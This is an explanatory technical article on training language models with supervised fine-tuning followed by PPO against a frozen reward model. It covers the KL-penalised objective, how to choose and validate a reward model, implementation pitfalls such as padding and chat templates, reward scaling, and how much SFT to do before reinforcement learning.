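# Supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO against fixed reward models: how to run it and how to reproduce it

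## The two-stage recipe and the ideas it rests on

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software generates a response by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and appending it to the text. Pre-training on large amounts of text makes a model good at this prediction, but the most probable continuation of a question is not necessarily a helpful answer. Supervised fine-tuning followed by proximal policy optimisation is a recipe for shifting the probabilities towards responses that people prefer.

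In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a team collects example responses to prompts and trains the model to predict their tokens. In the second, the model produces its own responses to a larger set of prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, scores each response with a single number. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes high-scoring responses more probable while limiting how far each update moves the model. The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout, and teams often download them ready-trained. The recipe shortens reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also includes gathering human judgements and training a reward model on them.

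### The four networks

PPO needs four networks, either in memory or ready to be loaded into it. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, lists each network's role and whether training changes it.

| Network | Starting weights | Output | Do its weights change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | A probability for each possible next token | Yes |
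| Reference model | SFT model | The same, for comparison with the policy | No |
| Reward model | Trained beforehand | One score for a whole response | No |
| Value model | Usually the reward model | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come | Yes |

The policy is the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are tokens. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy made at the end of SFT. Because the policy and reference model share an architecture, Shen and colleagues run them as one job and swap the weights in and out. The value model is specific to PPO. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a fourth large network on top of the three that simpler algorithms need. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning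 versus Reinforcement Learning*, note that recent work favours methods without it.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a prompt x and an example response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives the token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39, so training concentrates on tokens the model did not expect. The sum usually runs over the response alone. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, masks every token of the system and user messages. Its SFT stage is a warm start in the narrow sense: the base model did not reliably produce the tags that the scoring code looked for, and SFT taught it to.

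*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the imitation loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice among synonyms. The loss also rewards the model for imitating poor examples along with good ones. More examples do not fix these weaknesses, so a reward model is used to score whole responses.

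Teams usually train reward models on pairs. A person, or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in this form, turns scores into a probability of being picked:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss for one pair is

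L = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The size of the gaps is meaningful, but it depends on the labels, because the loss favours small gaps where people disagree a lot. Two reward models can therefore rank responses identically but score them on quite different scales.

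### The objective and its optimum

If PPO maximized only the score, the best policy would always give the same response to a prompt, the one with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, since any probability on the second-best response lowers the average score. With an imperfect reward model, the highest-scoring response may also be one that the model has scored wrongly.

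The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(policy‖reference)

The expectation E is over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy, where ρ is the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

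This objective has an exact solution, and deriving it takes only a few lines. For a fixed prompt, put both terms under one expectation:

E[r] − β·KL = − β·E[ log( π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses, and define

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting q gives

E[r] − β·KL(π‖ρ) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖q)

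The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals q. So the optimal policy is q, which is the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the first response's weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the second's is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second's share is 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45. At β = 0.2, the second's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8 and its share to about 0.94.

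| β | Optimal probability of the second response | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

A nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms. Evaluating the objective at β = 0.2 confirms the result. Its value at the optimum is 0.94 − 0.2 × 1.96, or 0.551. Always giving the second response would score 1 minus a penalty of 0.2 × log 10, or 0.539, and staying at the reference model would give 0.1.

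The score and β affect the optimum only through the ratio r/β. If the scores in the example are multiplied by 2.5, β = 0.5 produces the same policy that β = 0.2 produced before. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only alongside the scale of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another, after rescaling the scores to have variance 1 on samples from the reference model. Shen and colleagues used 0.003 to train a 70-billion-parameter model with a different reward model. Because the reward scales may differ, we can't conclude that their penalty was effectively ten times weaker than the one with β = 0.03. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimum unchanged.

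The other lesson is that the optimum is zero wherever ρ(y|x) is zero, however high the score, so the optimal policy can't produce a response that the reference model never produces. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore makes ρ(y|x) > 0 a condition of the result. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but in practice PPO can also miss responses that are merely very unlikely. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a score 1 above every alternative. At β = 0.05 the optimum would give it a probability of 0.998. But PPO learns only from rollouts, the responses it samples from the current policy, and Ziegler and colleagues sampled 2 million in a whole run, spread over many prompts. PPO would almost certainly never sample that response to that prompt, so its score would never affect training. The main argument for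 a warm start is that SFT has to make good responses common enough for PPO to sample them.

PPO is still needed even with the formula for the optimum, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments used 24-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10¹¹³ terms. They could estimate the optimum only for small departures from the reference model, by drawing many continuations from it and reweighting them. PPO was still well short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two teams with the same reference model, reward model, prompts and β therefore have the same target, but how close each gets depends on the length of the run and the details of the optimiser.

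### From Ziegler to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied PPO with this penalty to GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. One of their test cases used the complete two-stage recipe. They fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and then ran PPO against a fixed classifier that they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using its log odds as the score. PPO raised the score, but labellers preferred the output of a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons for 77% of the excerpts. The review classifier was usable as a reward model, but it did not measure what the labellers meant by a happy continuation.

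For summarisation, the same team had far more supervised data. It had the full training sets of CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset, and TL;DR, which contains about 3 million Reddit posts summarised by their authors. The team held out 30,000 TL;DR examples for validation. SFT was optional at this point, and some policies went straight from pre-training to PPO.

Stiennon and colleagues made the supervised model the standard starting point. They filtered TL;DR to 123,169 posts, held out about 5% of them, and fine-tuned on the rest. Then they collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model and ran PPO. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size did so in 43%.

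Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to general instructions. Their work on the InstructGPT models gave the pipeline its familiar three steps of demonstrations, preferences and PPO. The supervised set shrank to 12,725 training prompts, of which labellers wrote 11,295 and customers submitted 1,430. It contained fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the team built several prompts from a single instruction by changing the worked examples inside it. The reward model used about 33,000 prompts, and PPO used about 31,000 without any human labels. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

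Some current recipes, though, use a large supervised set rather than a small one. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use 9.01 million examples in *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, and argue that SFT builds capabilities that later stages only refine.

### Dropping the middle step

Preference collection was the costly part of the three-step pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened and trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ziegler and colleagues had tried collecting labels and retraining the reward model while PPO ran, but found the combined system hard to debug and its data quality hard to maintain. They recommended training the policy against a frozen reward model, then collecting another batch of labels and repeating.

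Once research groups began publishing trained reward models, other teams could skip the labelling. A team that downloads a reward model still has to run SFT and PPO and needs a set of prompts. Shen and colleagues released their reward model along with the policy they trained against it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports PPO runs against a new reward model and several existing ones. Its authors assembled the 1.25 million prompts for these runs without human annotators and kept them separate from the SFT prompts.

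Using a published reward model makes the work easier to repeat. A second round of labelling would produce different labels and so a different reward model, whereas a published file gives every team the same scores, provided that the first team names the exact version. However, a published reward model is usually less well matched to the policy it scores. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from their own supervised models, so their reward model had learned from responses much like those it would later score. A downloaded one has usually learned from some other model's responses and from the preferences of labellers outside the team using it. In PPO runs from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, those of decent quality or better led to similar policies. But results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models,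 or when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

Papers on this recipe use "reproducible" in at least three senses, and whether another team can reproduce a result depends on the sense.

The strictest form of reproduction is to run the same code on the same data with the same seed (the number that initialises a run's random choices) and get the same final weights, bit for bit. Rounding can prevent this, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. PPO magnifies such differences because it generates its own training data. One changed token changes the rest of the response, then the score, then the update and every rollout after it. Identical reruns are useful for finding bugs, but they aren't evidence that a result is typical, because rerunning a lucky seed gives the same lucky result.

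A looser standard of reproducibility is getting similar numbers across seeds, and early results were poor by that standard. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. They attributed one failed policy to randomness in reinforcement learning. They also omitted error bars from their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the variance between training runs, which was the largest source of variance. A single run of this recipe is therefore weak evidence for a small improvement.

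The third sense is reaching the same conclusion with an independent implementation. The best example is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues on Pythia, a family of open models. They trained with four seeds and published the failures too. They used different base models and a different tokenizer, a single learning rate where OpenAI had searched for one at each stage, and GPT-3.5 instead of people as the judge. The numbers could not match exactly, but the main finding held. Larger models gave better supervised summaries, more accurate reward models and policies that won more often against the human-written summaries.

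That success is stronger evidence for the recipe than any identical rerun could be, but it required the original code as well as the paper. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that they had to get right. One was the starting values of the reward model's final layer. The 2020 paper gave the wrong formula for these, and only the code showed what OpenAI had run.

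## Choosing a reward model and keeping it fixed

Teams usually look for a reward model on a leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they score the best of several responses highest. This accuracy is a reasonable way to rule out bad reward models, but it predicts much less reliably which of the good ones will train a particular SFT model well.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*RewardBench 2*, by Saumya Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them (factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and staying on topic), the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between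 right and wrong answers than among the right ones. A large gap between two equally good answers would lead PPO to favour one of them for no reason. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

Malik's team then checked whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, first with best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses without any retraining of the policy. The team drew 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the institute's own supervised model, on seven sets of tasks. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked responses. The team chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation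 may therefore be lower for a team with a strong SFT model.

The PPO results were quite different. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models, with β = 0.05 and prompts from the Tülu preference data. They averaged scores over nine tasks, and the SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward model's starting point and training data | Number | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
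|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu model, data including the Tülu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu model, same prompts, poor accuracy | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu model, only prompts from another dataset (Skywork) | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine adequate, well-matched reward models spanned 19 points in accuracy, but the policies trained with them spanned only about one point after PPO. The best PPO result came from a reward model with an accuracy of only 55.6. The most accurate of all 17 reward models, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, improved the policy by just 0.4 points.

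Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu models all descend from the same pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the later fine-tuning mattered too. Reward models that started from a Tülu checkpoint after its reinforcement learning stage did about as well as those that started from the SFT model, so an exact match with the SFT model does not seem necessary.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking among the SFT model's own responses, so they could rank what the policy produced at the start. The cause must be something that best-of-16 does not measure, such as how far apart the scores are or how the reward model scores responses that appear later in training. The gap persisted when the team reran these reward models at β = 0.0325. However, the mismatched groups contain only five reward models, and each PPO result is the best checkpoint from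 several hyperparameter settings. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer, because using a different one is complicated to implement. The experiment is good evidence that a mismatch can ruin a run, but it gives little indication of how much a mismatch would lower performance with other models.

Later work also finds that best-of-N is a poor substitute for a PPO run for comparing reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained in several ways, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a larger reward model as the judge. Three of them performed similarly in best-of-N, but the policies trained with PPO against two of those three quickly got worse.

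Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading its checkpoint. A team would start from its own SFT model and train on published preference data that covers its PPO prompts, so it would not need to collect labels. In their experiments, combining the Tülu dataset (about 270,000 pairs) with the Skywork dataset (about 80,000 pairs) gave better average accuracy than either alone, and training for a second epoch sometimes helped. After training, the team freezes the reward model, and it has to publish the weights if others are to reproduce the run. Downloading makes more sense when a published reward model already shares the policy's lineage and prompts, or when the aim is to repeat another team's experiment.

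### Preferences that come with the checkpoint

A ready-made reward model also inherits biases from its training data and from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models' included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

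Different preference data cannot explain this, because the difference remained when the team trained reward models from both families on identical data with identical settings. The underlying language models showed the same pattern in their token probabilities, even before instruction tuning. One-word answers are a narrow test, and we cannot infer from them how far PPO on ordinary prompts would move a policy. But the result complicates the advice to match lineages, because a reward model from the policy's own family probably shares its leanings and so is unlikely to correct them. In a related result, Malik and colleagues found that, across responses to 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did.

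Published reward models are also poor at identifying which response a particular user would prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets the user's stated preferences. The highest accuracy in any domain was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model used as a judge. Reward models that output a single score, as PPO requires, ranged from 48.50% to 74.95%, and a 20-billion-parameter one did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three domains.

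The evidence is thin for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark predicts PPO results well. They ran PPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with six reward models and compared how the resulting policies ranked with how the benchmark ranked the reward models. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their confidence intervals reflect the number of test prompts, and adding prompts would not make up for having only six reward models.

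### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation for why an accurate reward model can fail. They separate two properties. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model r and the true reward r* put in the same order:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) = sign(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)) ]

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy π gives to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

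Var[r(x,y)] = E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x))²] = ½·E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²]

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas variance depends on the distances between them and on which responses the policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy gives four responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Its accuracy is perfect and its variance is 0.000125. Another scores them, in the same order, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It ranks one of the six pairs incorrectly, but its variance is 0.1025, or 820 times as large.

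The gradient of the average score shows why this matters:

∇E[r] = E[ (r(x,y) − r̄(x))·∇log π(y|x) ]

If every likely response scores close to the average, the first factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too, which gives them a lower bound on training time:

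time to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount ≥ C·(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts at the start of training. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score. If the four-response example were typical of the prompts, the minimum training time would be about 9.4 times as long (the cube root of 820) with the perfectly accurate reward model. Because the bound is only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast training. A fast rise in the score is also of little use if the reward model is wrong.

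The same argument shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, because scores can be moved closer together without changing their order. A reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can still make training fast if it scores one good response far above the rest. The argument also shows that a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. If it separates only responses that the second policy almost never gives, that policy's usual responses get nearly equal scores. This might explain the results with the Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiments, but they don't rule out other explanations.

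To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate but flat, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. With all scores on a common scale, the five trained models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The flat model had a variance of 0.11.

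The flat model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised it more than training on ArmoRM directly. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the flat one, and the negative correlation is partly due to including the flat model. With longer training, the true reward under the trained models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

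The same team also tried four published reward models on several policies, and the best choice varied with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

Low reward variance should slow PPO too, because PPO follows an estimate of the same gradient, but the experiments do not show by how much. They used RLOO and GRPO, simpler algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt and need no value model. They also used a reward model in place of human judgement throughout. The proofs all assume exact gradients and tiny steps. The −1/3 bound covers ordinary language models, but the two further results assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every whole response and so cannot generalise from one response to a similar one.

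Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem. A factor of 10 raises their variance 100-fold but amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern.

### What has to stay fixed

A reward model's score depends on which version of the weights the software loads, how it turns the conversation into tokens, and where it reads the output. The model returns a number for any sequence of tokens, so mistakes in these steps usually cause no error message.

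Sites that host models let publishers replace files without changing the model's name, so a script that requests a model by name alone may load a different version next month. The script should request an exact revision, and the team should record a checksum of the weight files. The tokenizer and chat template are usually in separate files, which can change even when the weights do not. The reward model can also change during the run if the code shares its weights with the value model instead of copying them, because PPO will then train both. Comparing checksums of the reward model's loaded weights before and after the run will reveal this.

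The chat template is the arrangement of markers and fixed text that a developer puts around each message. The reward model was trained to score conversations in its own template, which may differ from the policy's. The safe procedure is to convert the policy's tokens back to plain text, remove the policy's markers, apply the reward model's template and tokenise the result with the reward model's tokeniser. Common mistakes include leaving the policy's markers in the text, omitting the system message and adding the start marker twice. Moving a space can also change the tokens, which is why the prompt ends without a space and the response begins with one in the summarisation pipeline that Huang and colleagues rebuilt.

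Padding can cause a subtler error, in which the code reads the score from the wrong token. Software adds padding tokens to make the sequences in a batch equally long, and the score is meaningful only at the token that ends the response. Huang and colleagues print the reward model's output at every token of one summary. It is −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token, which is the true score. Their code finds the first padding token after the response and steps back by one. If another team uses the same token for padding and for ending a response, as many do, the search stops at the end token, steps back to the question mark and returns 0.24 instead of 0.65.

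Errors in the reward model's scores change the optimum because they vary from one response to the next. The same error in every score would leave it unchanged. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.41 in one response's score changes its optimal odds against a correctly scored alternative by a factor of e^(0.41/0.05), or about 3,600.

Padding on the left can cause the same kind of failure. PPO code usually pads prompts on the left so that generation starts at the same position throughout the batch. A search for the first padding token in the whole sequence then returns position 0, and subtracting 1 gives −1, which Python treats as the last position. For a short response, that position holds padding. The code also has to make the reward model ignore the padding. When Huang and colleagues handled the padding correctly, switching it from one side to the other changed the average score of their largest reward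 model by only 0.0005, so a much larger difference points to a bug.

Truncating from the right can remove the end token, so the code may read the score in mid-sentence, and truncating from the left can remove the instruction that the response was meant to follow. Huang and colleagues shorten long Reddit posts by dropping the last paragraph, which in one example reduces a 519-token prompt to 449 tokens. A team that cut the same prompt at 512 tokens would be scoring responses to a different text, so the record needs the truncation rule as well as the limit.

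Numerical precision matters most when scores are large and close together. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so it rounds both 4.49 and 4.51 to 4.5. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision avoids rounding the score this way, but doesn't undo rounding in earlier layers. Quantising the reward model to save memory can also change its scores.

A quick test can catch most of these problems. The team runs the publisher's example code on about a hundred prompts and responses, including very short, very long and unfinished ones, and saves the text, token IDs and scores in a file. The PPO code should reproduce the token IDs exactly and the scores to within a small tolerance, whether it scores the examples in a mixed batch or one at a time. Another team can use the same file to confirm that it has the same reward function.

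### Shifting, scaling and clipping

A reward model's arbitrary zero point varies a lot between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds. The mean score on the validation data averaged 0.93 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.39. The spread of scores within each model was much more stable, averaging 1.36 ± 0.21.

They removed the arbitrary offset by making the reference responses average zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. They scored every human-written summary in the SFT data and subtracted the mean score from the bias of the reward model's last layer. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a response above the average reference. The shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it matters when the code uses a fixed number as a reward, such as the −1 that some implementations give to unfinished responses.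 If ordinary responses score around −5, a reward of −1 encourages the policy to leave responses unfinished.

Scaling makes values of β easier to compare. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, computed the mean m and standard deviation s of all 5,000 scores, and used

r′ = (r − m) / s

This centres the SFT model's responses, rather than the references, at zero. Either choice works if the team reports it. Only the ratio r/β affects the optimum, so β = 0.05 on scaled scores corresponds to 0.068 on the original scores when s is 1.36, and to 0.096 when s is 1.91. A paper should therefore report s along with β. Both m and s should stay frozen during PPO, because recomputing them on each batch, as reward whitening does, changes the reward for a given response during training.

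Clipping replaces any score above a limit c with c, and any score below −c with −c. It limits the influence of extreme scores, which may be errors, but it also changes the objective. If c is 3, responses with scaled scores of 3.5 and 6 both receive 3, so PPO has no reason to prefer the better one. Clipping also matters more as training goes on, because the policy's scores rise. For the largest reward model of Huang and colleagues, the highest validation score was on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit of 3 would already have affected some ordinary summaries. A team that clips should report c and track the share of rollouts that reach the limit. If that share keeps growing, clipping is removing more of the score differences between responses.

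### A test before PPO

The 5,000 responses used for scaling can also show whether a reward model suits the SFT model. They should be sampled on the PPO prompts, with the same temperature and length limit as PPO. Sampling them once is enough to compare several candidate reward models.

The first thing to compute is how much of the variation in scores lies within prompts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompt averages

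Only the variation within prompts can teach the policy which response to prefer. The rest reflects some prompts getting higher scores than others whatever the response. Here are two reward models scoring four responses to each of two prompts:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on prompt 1 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Scores on prompt 2 | −2.1, −2.0, −2.0, −1.9 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
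| Average variance within a prompt | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the prompt averages | 9 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance within prompts | 0.06% | 67% |
| Best-to-worst gap after scaling | 0.07 | 2.3 |

Model A has the larger overall spread of scores, but almost none of it helps PPO, and a histogram of all the scores would not show this problem. At β = 0.05, even the optimal policy would raise the odds of the best response over the worst by a factor of only 3.8.

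Razin and colleagues scaled the total variance to 1, so the variances they report roughly equal this share. It was 31% to 63% for their trained reward models and 11% for the flat one. These figures are useful for comparison but are not established thresholds.

The average can hide a group of prompts with no spread, as it would for the flat model, so the team should also look at the distribution across prompts. Reading the responses to the flattest prompts can help show the cause. If the responses are nearly identical, the SFT model lacks variety on those prompts, and another reward model will not help much. If they differ in quality but score the same, the problem is the reward model. Dropping flat prompts may be worthwhile, though the evidence comes from preference optimisation, not PPO. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), training on the 10% of prompts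 with the most varied preferences gave a win rate of 37.0% on a standard benchmark, against a peak of 36.5% with the full dataset.

A spread in scores is useful only if the reward model ranks responses correctly. To check this, people or a strong AI judge compare pairs of the SFT model's responses without seeing the scores, and the team counts how often the reward model agrees. The sample has to be fairly large because, at around 65% agreement, 200 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, as wide as the whole difference between the best and worst of the five trained reward models above. A thousand pairs reduce it to ±3. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a few dozen prompts also helps, as does checking whether length or formatting predicts the score within a prompt.

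A candidate with little spread within prompts, or with agreement close to 50%, is not worth a PPO run. Among the rest, a reward model from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts, is a better choice than one with a few more points of benchmark accuracy, judging by the PPO results of Malik and colleagues. The test of spread and agreement covers only responses that the SFT model already gives, so it cannot reveal scoring errors on responses that the policy learns to give during PPO. If two candidates still look equally good, it is better to decide with a short PPO run for each, judged by something other than its own reward model, than by the leaderboard.

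## How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

Teams test a reward model on responses from their SFT model, so they need to decide early which examples to use for SFT, how many times to repeat them and when to stop. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the SFT model with the best benchmark scores, which teams commonly keep, is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Most of those experiments used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO against a learned reward model.

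### What PPO needs from the SFT model

The SFT model has to finish its responses with an end token, because the score is read at that token. If 5% of responses reach the length limit first, about 26 in every 512 rollouts get either a meaningless score or a fixed penalty. Every SFT example finishes with an end token, but this teaches the model to stop only if the token counts towards the loss. If the code uses the same token for padding and ending, and leaves padding out of the loss, it leaves out the end token too, and the model is never trained to stop.

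The SFT model also has to write responses that the reward model can score accurately. Reward models learn mostly from fluent text, so their scores for garbled or off-topic text are very unreliable. If the SFT model often writes such text, PPO will train it on those scores.

Responses to the same prompt have to differ too, because PPO can make a better response more likely only after sampling one. SFT tends to reduce this variety, since the loss falls whenever the model gives an example's next token a higher probability. Suppose a response has ten points with two possible continuations each. If the model gives the more likely option a probability of 0.8 at each point, it produces its most likely response 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 0.99 it does so 90% of the time, so the scores for a prompt barely vary and the gradient is small.

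More SFT therefore makes the format more reliable but the responses less varied, and the best amount is somewhere in between.

### Choosing the examples

There is no standard size for the SFT sample. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, cites studies in which fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough, and an extreme case that used ten. The Rufus-Air recipe uses 9.01 million. Small samples work when the model already has the skill and only needs to learn when and in what form to use it, but teaching it new knowledge takes more examples.

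The source of the examples can matter more than their number. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models (which take images as well as text) on solutions written by larger models. Solutions from the same model family barely changed performance on unrelated benchmarks, while solutions from a different source lowered it more. The same-family solutions were probably closer to what the model would have written itself, so SFT had less to change.

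Choosing the easiest examples is risky. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that training on the shortest solutions in a maths dataset raised the SFT score faster than training on a random sample, but produced clearly worse models after reinforcement learning. The short solutions resembled what the models already wrote.

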